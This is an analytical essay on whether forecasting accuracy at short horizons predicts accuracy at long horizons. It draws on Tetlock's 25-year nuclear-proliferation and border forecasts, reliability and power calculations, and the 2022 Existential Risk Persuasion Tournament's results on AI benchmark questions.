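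Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in how its forecasters compare with AI systems. In 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objected that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The objection is correct whatever the company's motives, because no ten-year question from 2024 can resolve before 2034.

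The benchmark's current ranking method also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same at every distance. AI systems and people now answer different questions, so the organisers adjust each score for the difficulty of the question. For dataset questions, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describes a "two-way fixed effects model", which treats a score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. If each resolution date counts as a separate question, the model can allow for longer forecasts being harder, but the forecaster's number stays the same. This matches the case in the first table where B worsens as fast as A. A ranking built this way can be fair at six months without showing whether the curves cross later.

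### A score that gives more weight to late forecasts

People who study tournaments have also tried to put time into the score itself. Schuler and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score, which averages a forecaster's daily errors and counts some days more than others:

time-weighted score = Σ (weight on day t × error on day t) / Σ (weight on day t)

The weight has to rise as the question gets closer to resolution. They recommend using the number of days since the question opened. A person with no forecast on a given day gets the score for saying that all outcomes are equally likely, which penalizes waiting to see what happens.

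The time-weighted score gives the most weight to a question's last days, so it rewards late accuracy more than early accuracy. On a question that is open for 90 days, the second half carries about 75% of the weight. If one person says 90% for the correct answer in the first half and 50% in the second, and another does the reverse, each has an ordinary Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better). Their time-weighted scores are 0.19 for the person who was right early and 0.07 for the person who was right late.

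Schuler and colleagues defend this by arguing that forecasting gets easier as information arrives, so someone who is accurate at first and inaccurate later was probably lucky at first. This is a reasonable way to judge someone who will follow a question until it closes. It is less suited to finding people whose early forecasts are good, and someone who must act now on a forecast about 2050 needs good early forecasts. It would also penalise a forecaster like B, who is relatively strong far from the event and relatively weak close to it.

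The choice of score affects which forecasters look good, even when the forecasts are the same. In the Good Judgment Project data, the simple Brier score was only moderately related to the scores that take timing into account, with regression coefficients of 0.63 to 0.69, while the timing scores agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.94 to 1.00). The project's training and teamwork programmes were associated with better simple Brier scores but no detectable improvement on the timing scores. Anyone who claims that rankings persist therefore needs to say which score produced them.

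### Why old forecasts rarely settle the matter

One could avoid waiting by checking the accuracy of long-range forecasts made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from past exercises. Two of his seven reasons are vague wording and missing probabilities, which make many old forecasts impossible to grade.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast said about 232 million people in the United States would be aged 14 or over by 2000. The two sources researchers found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast said 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Whether it was right depends on what counts as a city, and the available sources had figures for other years but not for 2000.

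It is also often unclear how hard the forecasts were. In Tetlock's study of political experts, every question had a fixed set of possible answers, so he could compare the experts with random guessing. Most long-range exercises have no such baseline. The incentives to be accurate were weak too. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked the forecasts afterward.

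He also complains that few studies support a confident conclusion about why some forecasts were better than others, and that the forecasts differ from the ones his organisation needed for its grants. He commissioned a new study from researchers who had already graded many old forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some odd verdicts.

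The most serious gap in the evidence on ranking is that long-range forecasting exercises seldom had several people answer the same questions. Testing whether the best short-range forecasters are also the best long-range forecasters requires many people's answers to the same long-range questions, along with those people's scores on short-range questions. A single expert panel's list of predictions for 2000 isn't enough, even if every prediction was clear and every outcome is known. Tetlock's experts, some of whose forecasts ran for 25 years, come closest to meeting these conditions.

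### How luck hides horizon transfer

Even if someone had short-range and long-range scores for the same people, the correlation between the two would understate how well skill carries over, because luck affects both sets of scores.

As before, treat each measured score as skill plus luck. If a person's luck on the short questions is unrelated to their luck on the long ones, and neither is related to skill, luck adds nothing to the covariance between the two scores. The covariance is then

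true correlation × spread of short-range skill × spread of long-range skill

where "spread" means standard deviation. To get the observed correlation, divide this by the spread of the measured short-range scores and the spread of the measured long-range scores. For each set of scores, the spread of skill divided by the spread of the measured scores is the square root of the reliability. This gives

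observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short scores × reliability of long scores)

Unreliable scores lower the observed correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy, an effect called attenuation. The short scores have an estimated reliability of about 0.65, based on the tournament data. There is no good estimate for the long scores, so this calculation assumes 0.10. If skill transferred perfectly, the true correlation would be 1 and the observed correlation would be √(0.65 × 0.10), or about 0.25. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would be about 0.13.

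In this example, skill carries over perfectly, yet the correlation is only 0.25. A reader used to the 0.65 from the Good Judgment Project would wrongly take that as evidence that skill mostly fails to carry over.

Small correlations are also hard to tell apart from zero. A standard formula gives the number of people a study needs:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

Here r is the correlation the researchers would observe on average. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of passing it. The arctanh function puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is about the same size whatever their value. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 takes about 123 forecasters, and detecting one of 0.127 (the unrounded form of 0.13) takes about 484. The next table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities, with the number of forecasters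 rounded to the nearest ten.

| Reliability of long scores | Observed correlation, perfect transfer | People needed | Observed correlation, true correlation 0.5 | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 240 | 0.09 | 960 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 120 | 0.13 | 480 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 60 | 0.18 | 240 |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 30 | 0.25 | 120 |

All of these people would need scores on long-range questions, which rules out most existing groups. PredictionBook had 76 users with more than 100 forecasts. Even if those users had made all 1,369 of the site's forecasts that looked more than five years ahead, they would have averaged only 18 each. If the long-range scores had a reliability of 0.10, a study of 76 people would have about a 59% chance of detecting perfect transfer and a 19% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. A study of the 39 superforecasters in ForecastBench would have about a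 one in three chance of detecting perfect transfer.

With 100 forecasters and a true correlation of 0.5, about three in four studies would find no significant relationship between short-range and long-range accuracy, so a null result would be weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over.

### Few questions, and linked ones

An assumed reliability of 0.10 may seem pessimistic, but there are several reasons to expect a low number.

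Few people have 50 resolved forecasts that looked ten years ahead, and luck has a large effect on rankings even over that many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a simulated tournament of 50 questions in which a forecaster with deliberately noisy probabilities beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

The questions are also linked, so they provide less information than their number suggests. Dillon points out that long-range forecasts tend to share sources of error, such as the pace of economic growth or the state of international relations, and that the pandemic probably affected many forecasts made in 2015. A shock that lowers everyone's scores equally doesn't change the ranking, but a shock does change it when forecasters disagreed about the shared cause. Someone who in 2015 expected fast economic growth would have made many forecasts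 that depended on that judgement, and those forecasts would have tended to succeed or fail together.

If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of c, then m questions contain as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With 20 questions and c = 0.5, that is about 1.9. Adding more questions of the same sort hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/c, which here is 2.

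The guess of 0.10 can be checked against the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people's scores on the two halves of a season correlated at about 0.36 with seven questions in each half, and at about 0.6 with 27. By the Spearman–Brown formula, those correlations imply a reliability of 0.05 to 0.07 for a single question, and of 0.09 to 0.13 for 1.9 independent questions. So twenty strongly linked long-range questions would have a reliability of about 0.10 if each were as good a test of skill as a question in that competition. The value of c is also a guess, and if it were 0.2, the same twenty questions would be equivalent to about four independent ones.

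Nested questions, which ask about the same event with different deadlines, are an extreme case. Suppose a survey asks whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035, by 2045 and by 2055. If it arrives in 2034, all three resolve Yes at once, and a forecaster who was right about that one event gets credit three times. ForecastBench has a milder version of the problem because its eight dates apply to the same statistic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that forecasts for different dates can be dependent even when an analysis treats them as separate questions.

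A fall in accuracy can also lower reliability. If everyone's scores move towards the same level at long range, differences in skill shrink and luck accounts for more of the remaining variation in scores. Halving the spread of skill cuts its variance to a quarter, so if the variance due to luck stayed the same, a reliability of 0.65 would fall to about 0.32.

Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but the result depends heavily on the reliability of the long-range scores, which they don't know well. An observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of 0.59 if that reliability is 0.10, and 0.83 if it is 0.05. Researchers usually estimate reliability by splitting the questions into two halves and measuring how well people's scores on them agree. If the questions are linked, the halves will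 agree partly because the same luck affects both, so the estimated reliability will be too high and the corrected figure for horizon transfer will be too low.

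## Political experts scored after 5, 10 and 25 years

Most of Tetlock's study of political experts dealt with forecasts of one to five years, but a small part covered events up to 25 years away.

### Forecasts of one to five years

Over almost 20 years, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people whose work involved some political or economic prediction, such as economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the typical question, in which the expert spread ten points over three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election. The lowest benchmark was a "dart-throwing chimp" that gives each outcome one chance in three.

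*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Specialists did no better inside their own fields than outside them. Knowledge did help to a point, since Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, but Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions made random guessing look too good because they left out absurd answers that any expert would have dismissed.

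Accuracy fell for both specialists and non-specialists as they forecast further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, period and subject. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy had declined towards chance but by less than he had assumed, although people often summarise the result as experts being no better than chance at five years. He also quotes Tetlock saying there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock's 2005 book could not test that claim, because only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by then.

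Thinking style was the only trait that consistently separated good forecasters from bad ones. "Foxes", who combine many smaller ideas, qualify their claims and change their minds more readily, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who confidently explain everything with one big idea. Tetlock borrowed the labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book of the same title, reports that foxes beat hedgehogs on both short and long questions, and that hedgehogs forecasting in their own fields were notably weak on the long ones. Tetlock (2007) said much the same about hedgehogs in a Long Now Foundation talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, but added that the foxes' success stood out especially on short-term forecasts, according to a summary of the talk. So the foxes stayed ahead, and their lead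 over specialist hedgehogs probably widened on longer questions, though neither account gives figures for the gap. A shrinking lead would have been a warning that hedgehogs might overtake them at still longer ranges.

LeCompte also mentions that individuals who did better on short-term questions did better on long-term ones, and on questions outside their own fields. This is rank persistence measured on individuals, but only from short to medium horizons, because the book's "long-term" questions mostly ran for three to five years. LeCompte gives no correlation, so the effect could be strong or slight.

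Some hedgehogs, who had scored worse than the foxes, objected that Tetlock's questions closed too soon. They made the crossing-curves argument that single events are hard to predict but the long-run direction of the world is clear, so time would prove them right. According to Collins, Tetlock replied that hedgehogs held very different ideologies and only a few of them could be right about the long run. This is a good defense of foxes as a group, but the most accurate individual at 25 years could still have been a hedgehog whose one big idea happened to be true, and whom nobody could have identified from five-year scores.

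### The 25-year questions

Tetlock also asked small groups some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year deadline passed in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988. The researchers counted four of them as proliferation experts because they said that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997, Tetlock asked people to claim expertise only if they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. Of the 34 people that year, 11 counted as proliferation experts and nine as experts on borders and secession, and a person could count as both. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, not members of the public.

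For the proliferation question, forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The border questions, which Tetlock asked only in 1997, covered 40 cases in which a region might break away or a border between states might move. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

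Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly and left out countries where the answer was obvious, such as Iceland on nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted to give forecasters "a sporting chance", because asking who would be US president in 25 years, for example, would have shown only that nobody can predict it.

Forecasters had to give probabilities in steps of 10%, from 0 to 100%. When some complained that the scale was too coarse for unlikely events, Tetlock told them to round down to 0 if the probability felt closer to 0 than to 10%. In total, 65% of answers were zero. This rounding makes little difference to Brier scores. Someone who believed 4% but answered 0 improves their score by 0.0016 if the event doesn't happen. Rounding makes a large difference to log scores, and the researchers replaced every 0 with 1% and every 100% with 99% to keep those scores finite. The study therefore can't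 distinguish a person who thought a country had a 4% chance of getting the bomb from one who thought it had a 0.01% chance.

### The scores

The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate column shows the score for forecasting every case at the same probability, the percentage of cases that happened by that deadline, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
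|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On proliferation, the experts had about half the error of the base-rate forecast at 25 years, and the non-experts had about a fifth less error than the base-rate forecast. On borders, experts and non-experts were equally accurate throughout. Both groups had about a third less error than the base-rate forecast at ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

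Tetlock and colleagues fitted straight lines to the scores to measure how quickly accuracy declined. Scores worsened by about 0.002 a year on proliferation and 0.005 a year on borders, where expertise gave no advantage to begin with.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, uses another measure, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On proliferation, the experts went from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts went from 0.93 to 0.89, so the experts' lead was larger at the longer range. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

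Proliferation experts did not earn their good marks on the bombs that did appear by predicting bombs everywhere. When they put the probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. The researchers had expected some overprediction from the experts, who have a professional interest in proliferation being a big problem. In *Expert Political Judgment*, by contrast, specialists had overestimated rare events more than non-specialists did.

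### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will miss things, such as how difficult it is to build a weapon. Border disputes are more common and require less technical knowledge, so outsiders can judge them about as well as specialists can.

Political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose comments on the study Tetlock and colleagues summarize, thinks expertise helps when a process is moderately regular, because everybody can predict a very regular process and nobody can predict one that is too irregular. He adds that some things may be easier to predict at long range than at short range, such as the effect of economic development on democracy. If he is right, accuracy does not always decline with range, and how fast it declines depends on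 the subject.

Etel Solingen thinks the non-experts assumed, as many scholars did at the time, that a state with armed neighbours and no reliable protector will eventually want its own bomb. The 25-year forecasts partly fit this. On average, non-experts gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance and Taiwan 7%, while experts gave them 6% and 1%. But non-experts gave only 51% to 54% to India, Pakistan and North Korea, which later declared and tested weapons, while experts gave them 71% to 75%. The experts' largest error was on Iran, which they gave 52%, slightly above the non-experts' 46%.

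As an example of this knowledge, one expert wrote in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and that sanctions would be too weak in South Asia and North Korea. The researchers suspect that a simple checklist could reproduce most of this skill. It would cover whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether alliances or outside pressure could stop it from seeking a bomb.

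These explanations all concern knowledge of one subject, not general forecasting skill. This suggests that the advantage that lasts over 25 years may have a different source from a superforecaster's advantage over six months.

### How many events the scores rest on

Because the questions are nested, the 5-, 10- and 25-year deadlines are a single test for most countries. Of the 21 countries and groups in the 1997 survey, 19 never declared a bomb, so their answer was No at all three deadlines. Pakistan tested in 1998, so its answer was Yes at all three. Only North Korea, which first tested in 2006, had different answers at different deadlines. In the 1988 survey, the answer changed between deadlines for India, Pakistan and North Korea. Across both surveys, the answer was the same at all three deadlines in 38 of the 42 cases.

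In an invented example, one forecaster in 1997 gives Pakistan a 60% chance of getting the bomb within five years, 70% within ten and 80% within 25, while another gives 20%, 40% and 50%. Pakistan gets the bomb in 1998, so the first forecaster's Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, and the second's are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25 (lower is better). The first forecaster does better at all three horizons, but all three scores depend on something that happened within about a year. Some of the persistence in accuracy between horizons would therefore appear even if nobody could see further than 1998.

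Counting every deadline, the two surveys also had only ten Yes outcomes on proliferation, from three countries. Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five, North Korea's 2006 test for three and India's 1998 tests for two. India tested just before Pakistan, so seven of the ten came from closely linked tests by two neighbours.

One of the more striking figures rests on a single event. Tetlock and colleagues write that a decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with a false alarm rate of 4%. But the only proliferation event within a five-year deadline was Pakistan in the 1997 survey, and 11 experts gave forecasts for it. So 82% means that nine of the 11 experts gave Pakistan a probability of at least 30%.

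Only part of this evidence is long-range. North Korea's test, for the people surveyed in 1988, was the one proliferation event that happened more than ten years after a forecast of it. Thirteen people made that forecast, four of them experts. The correct "No" forecasts over 25 years are also long-range successes, though some, such as the one for Sweden, can't have been very hard. The border questions are a better test of long-range accuracy, because four of the nine changes came between ten and 25 years after the forecast. The experts had no advantage on those questions. However, the nine changes overlap, since three of them involve Ethiopia.

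By a rough breakdown of the published averages and standard deviations, the experts' lead on proliferation grew partly because more of the questions had resolved Yes by the later deadlines. It also grew because non-experts raised their probabilities more for countries that never declared a bomb. The experts' advantage on events that happened did not grow. Their average Brier score on those events was better than the non-experts' by about 0.17 at five years and about 0.15 at both ten and 25.

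The statistical tests treat the questions as more independent than they were. The researchers averaged each group's scores for every country, survey year and deadline, which gave 126 pairs of numbers, and found a highly significant difference between experts and non-experts (t = 4.50, where about 2 is the usual threshold). If the repeated questions about each country added no new information, there would be only about 22 independent pairs and t would be about 1.9. The correct value is probably between the two, so the experts' edge on proliferation is likely real but much less certain than the published test suggests.

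### Groups and individuals

The study compares the average expert with the average non-expert. The researchers did not report how closely each person's rank at five years matched their rank at 25. With 34 people, they could have reliably detected only a correlation of about 0.46 or higher. They chose their experts by what they worked on, whereas the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters by past accuracy.

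The results are consistent with groups keeping their accuracy rankings over longer ranges. The group that led on proliferation at ten years still led at 25, and the groups that tied on borders at five years were still tied at 25. Two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but a reversal in either would have been evidence against one.

The researchers also averaged the forecasts of random groups of different sizes and scored the results. Averaging helped most at 25 years. With enough forecasters, a more elaborate method designed to combine information that different people hold did best at five and ten years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25. Their explanation is that over shorter periods people disagree partly because they know different things, while at 25 years they disagree mostly because of noise. If so, differences between individuals at long range reflect little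 skill, and a ranking of individuals would have low reliability even though the group average was useful.

### Adding up risk over time

The same forecasts allow a check on how people reason about risk that accumulates. If an event has the same probability f in every five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Someone who says 20% for five years should therefore say 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Adding up the periods would give 40% and 100%, while staying too close to the starting number might give 25% and 30%.

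Tetlock and colleagues used each person's five-year forecast to calculate what the formula implied for ten and 25 years. The actual forecasts differed from the formula's values by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for simple addition. People whose five-year forecast was 10% or more mostly raised their longer-range forecasts by less than the formula requires. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, so the researchers conclude that coherent reasoning is associated with accuracy.

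The evidence for that link is weak. In a regression, expertise did not significantly predict how closely people followed the formula (p = 0.31). Many forecasts were zero at every deadline, which fits the formula perfectly without any reasoning about risk. The formula also assumes that the risk is steady. The researchers accept that it may not be for borders, but they doubt that a changing risk explains the results for 1997 to 2022. A stronger test would be to check whether, within each group, individuals who followed the formula more closely also had better scores.

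They also projected accuracy past 25 years. For each group and subject, they fitted the curve

Brier score at t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

where α is the number of years at which the score would reach 0.5 and β sets how steeply it rises. The curve starts at zero, because forecasters are assumed to know the present. On proliferation, experts and non-experts both stay better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, for 100 years, with the experts well ahead. On borders, both groups reach 0.25 just after 50 years. A curve of this kind drawn through the rounded proliferation scores at five and 25 years gives the experts about 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100, and the non-experts about 0.12 and 0.18.

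These projections deserve little weight. Each curve has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to only three horizons, so many curves would fit about equally well but give different results at 100 years. A score of 0.25 is also easy to beat for events that rarely happen. On borders, always forecasting the base rate scored 0.17 at 25 years. The researchers themselves say that a strong case for long-range skill would need a theory of what is predictable, not just extrapolation.

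### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The first two deadlines have passed, and the other two fall in 2047 and 2097. The table shows each group's average answers next to the probabilities calculated from its ten-year figure with the compounding formula.

| Years ahead | Experts | Implied by experts' ten-year figure | Non-experts | Implied by non-experts' ten-year figure |
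|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The proliferation experts thought nuclear war was much less likely within ten years than the non-experts did, but the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years. So the experts' better scores at the shorter horizons don't help anyone choose between the two groups' forecasts for 2097, because those forecasts are nearly identical.

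The two groups seem to have reached similar 100-year estimates in different ways. The experts' answers are close to a constant risk of about half a percent a year. The non-experts started with much higher estimates, then raised them far too little for a constant risk. Averaging exaggerates this somewhat, because when people in a group assume different constant risks, their average rises more slowly than it would under a single constant risk. Still, the groups may agree at 100 years partly because the non-experts miscalculated how risk accumulates, in which case the agreement doesn't independently confirm the experts' view.

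Since there was no nuclear war by 2022, whoever gave it the lowest probability got the best score. People who believed that nuclear deterrence was robust gave lower probabilities than people who thought it fragile, so they scored better. They may have understood deterrence better, or the world may have been lucky, and one 25-year stretch of history isn't enough to tell which.

The researchers rescored the forecasts as though a nuclear war had happened, to see how much the results depended on luck. Lower is better for both scores.

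| Case | Experts, Brier | Non-experts, Brier | Experts, log | Non-experts, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

Either war reverses the ranking, and an early war reverses it by more, because the questions for both deadlines then resolve Yes. The researchers point out that this follows from logic, so no later study could overturn it. Whenever the best forecasters give a disaster a lower probability than everyone else does, they will lose the top ranking if it happens. This applies to any catastrophe, including one caused by AI. The researchers recommend log scores over Brier scores for questions of this kind.

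Other hypothetical changes to history mattered less. The researchers judged that Iran getting the bomb was the only proliferation outcome that came moderately close to happening. Counting Iran as a nuclear state from 2008 slightly increased the experts' lead, because they had given it a higher probability. Adding an imagined arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got weapons reduced that lead only from about 0.03 to 0.02. The proliferation result therefore does not depend on one close call, unlike the nuclear war result, which depends entirely on one event not happening.

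### Skeptics and Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their study as a contest between two schools of thought. Radical Skeptics think long-range political forecasting is futile. They argue that small accidents can change the course of history, that nobody can measure those accidents well enough to foresee them, and that apparent long-range skill is luck. Tetlock and colleagues cite Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, as someone who has declared such skill impossible. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) is one of his published replies to Tetlock. Moderate Meliorists think that some things can be predicted a long way ahead and others can't, because some systems tend to correct themselves when disturbed. They expect the quality of the forecasters to matter where prediction is possible.

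Both sides can cite the 25-year study. Meliorists can point to the proliferation experts, who beat both educated generalists and the base rate while spending a minute on each country. Skeptics can point to the border questions and argue that Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects in a calm period of history. They can also argue that the proliferation experts succeeded only by ruling out countries that any newspaper reader would have ruled out, such as Sweden and Brazil. The Meliorists have the stronger case on that last point, because the experts still did better when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases, and when they added Iran and other states that monitoring agencies were watching.

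The objection about the choice of questions is harder to answer, and the researchers accept it. They also acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule, and say it is surprising that they found anything worth writing up. The study was never a priority in the larger project because few people expected to find skill at 25 years.

They propose that the two schools state in advance how large an effect of expertise they expect. The effect size is the average gap between experts and non-experts divided by how much that gap varies from question to question. In their example, Skeptics predict an effect size of 0 beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Meliorists predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For proliferation, the effect size was 0.40 with the five-year forecasts included.

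Taken at face value, and assuming bell curves, the 0.40 result on proliferation is about 800 times as likely if the Meliorists are right as if the Skeptics are. But the 0.40 figure is uncertain, and the ratio drops to about 2.7 if the proliferation data amount to about 22 independent questions, as in the cautious case above. On borders, the effect was about 0.08 in the non-experts' favour, which supports the Skeptics by about 2.4 to 1 if we treat those data as 40 independent questions. The cautious proliferation ratio and the borders ratio roughly cancel out, so someone undecided between the two predictions before reading the study should still be nearly undecided.

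The schools also disagree about what to do with a good track record. Meliorists argue that giving the best past forecasters no weight requires certainty that some break in history has made their record uninformative. Skeptics reply that false reassurance about unknowable things does more harm than a missed chance to improve foresight. The researchers add a concern that supports the Skeptics' caution. Their top forecasters came closest to treating risk as steady, which would make them less accurate if events suddenly became more frequent. They suggest that maximizing accuracy in short tournaments may reduce it in longer ones, which would be a reason for the curves to cross.

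Poast questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to the instability of its past, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so a plain Brier score would penalize him for a claim he never made, that instability would return even if NATO survived. This matters more at longer horizons, because the conditions behind a forecast have more time to change.

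Tetlock and colleagues suggest a follow-up tournament running from 2024 to 2049. The organisers would have to choose questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, which would itself require forecasting the next 25 years. One of the researchers' proposals is to let Skeptics and Meliorists take turns nominating questions designed to defeat the other side.

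## AI forecasts that can now be scored

Tetlock's 25-year questions were about nuclear weapons and national borders. The best evidence on AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. The same people also answered many shorter-range questions, the first of which have now resolved.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

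In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's team advertised for people to answer questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over three ranges: under three years, ten years, and 30 years or more. Most dated questions ended up with deadlines in 2024, 2030 or 2050, which are short, medium and long horizons on the scale used here. The questions about catastrophe and extinction ran to 2100. Because the same people answered at every horizon, the organisers can eventually correlate their accuracy across horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2023 that it planned to do so.

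The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the numbers. This discrepancy does not affect what follows.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. After that, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these stages and counts 59 questions. The institute counted 172 when scoring the forecasts, probably because many questions covered several dates or had several parts.

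Participants could win prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions, paid after those dates. A prize for accuracy on the 2100 questions would come too late to motivate participants, so the organisers also tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the other participants' forecasts well.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, their scores reflect the accuracy of experts who already took these risks seriously more than that of AI researchers in general.

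### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant.

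That doesn't prove the groups were equally good. With about 80 people in each group, and taking the standard deviation to be the spread between individuals, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.43 standard deviations. It could have missed a moderate lead for either group, but probably not a large one. The same scoring detected a large gap between the public and the participants, with educated members of the public scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

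Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. If a technology's price fell from $10 to $9 last year, the first rule predicts $9 for next year and the second predicts $8. The institute attributes this result to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept moving as before. Most of the 38 questions therefore rewarded people who expected nothing unusual, so a good score reflects that expectation more than skill at spotting a break in a trend.

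Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Opposite errors on AI and on climate technology

Forecasters' worst results were on questions about AI. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

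| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast that resolved Yes, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, so answering 50% every time would have beaten both. Their average log scores are 2.60 and 1.55, respectively. But these four questions were the big surprises, so the figures exaggerate how badly people forecast AI overall.

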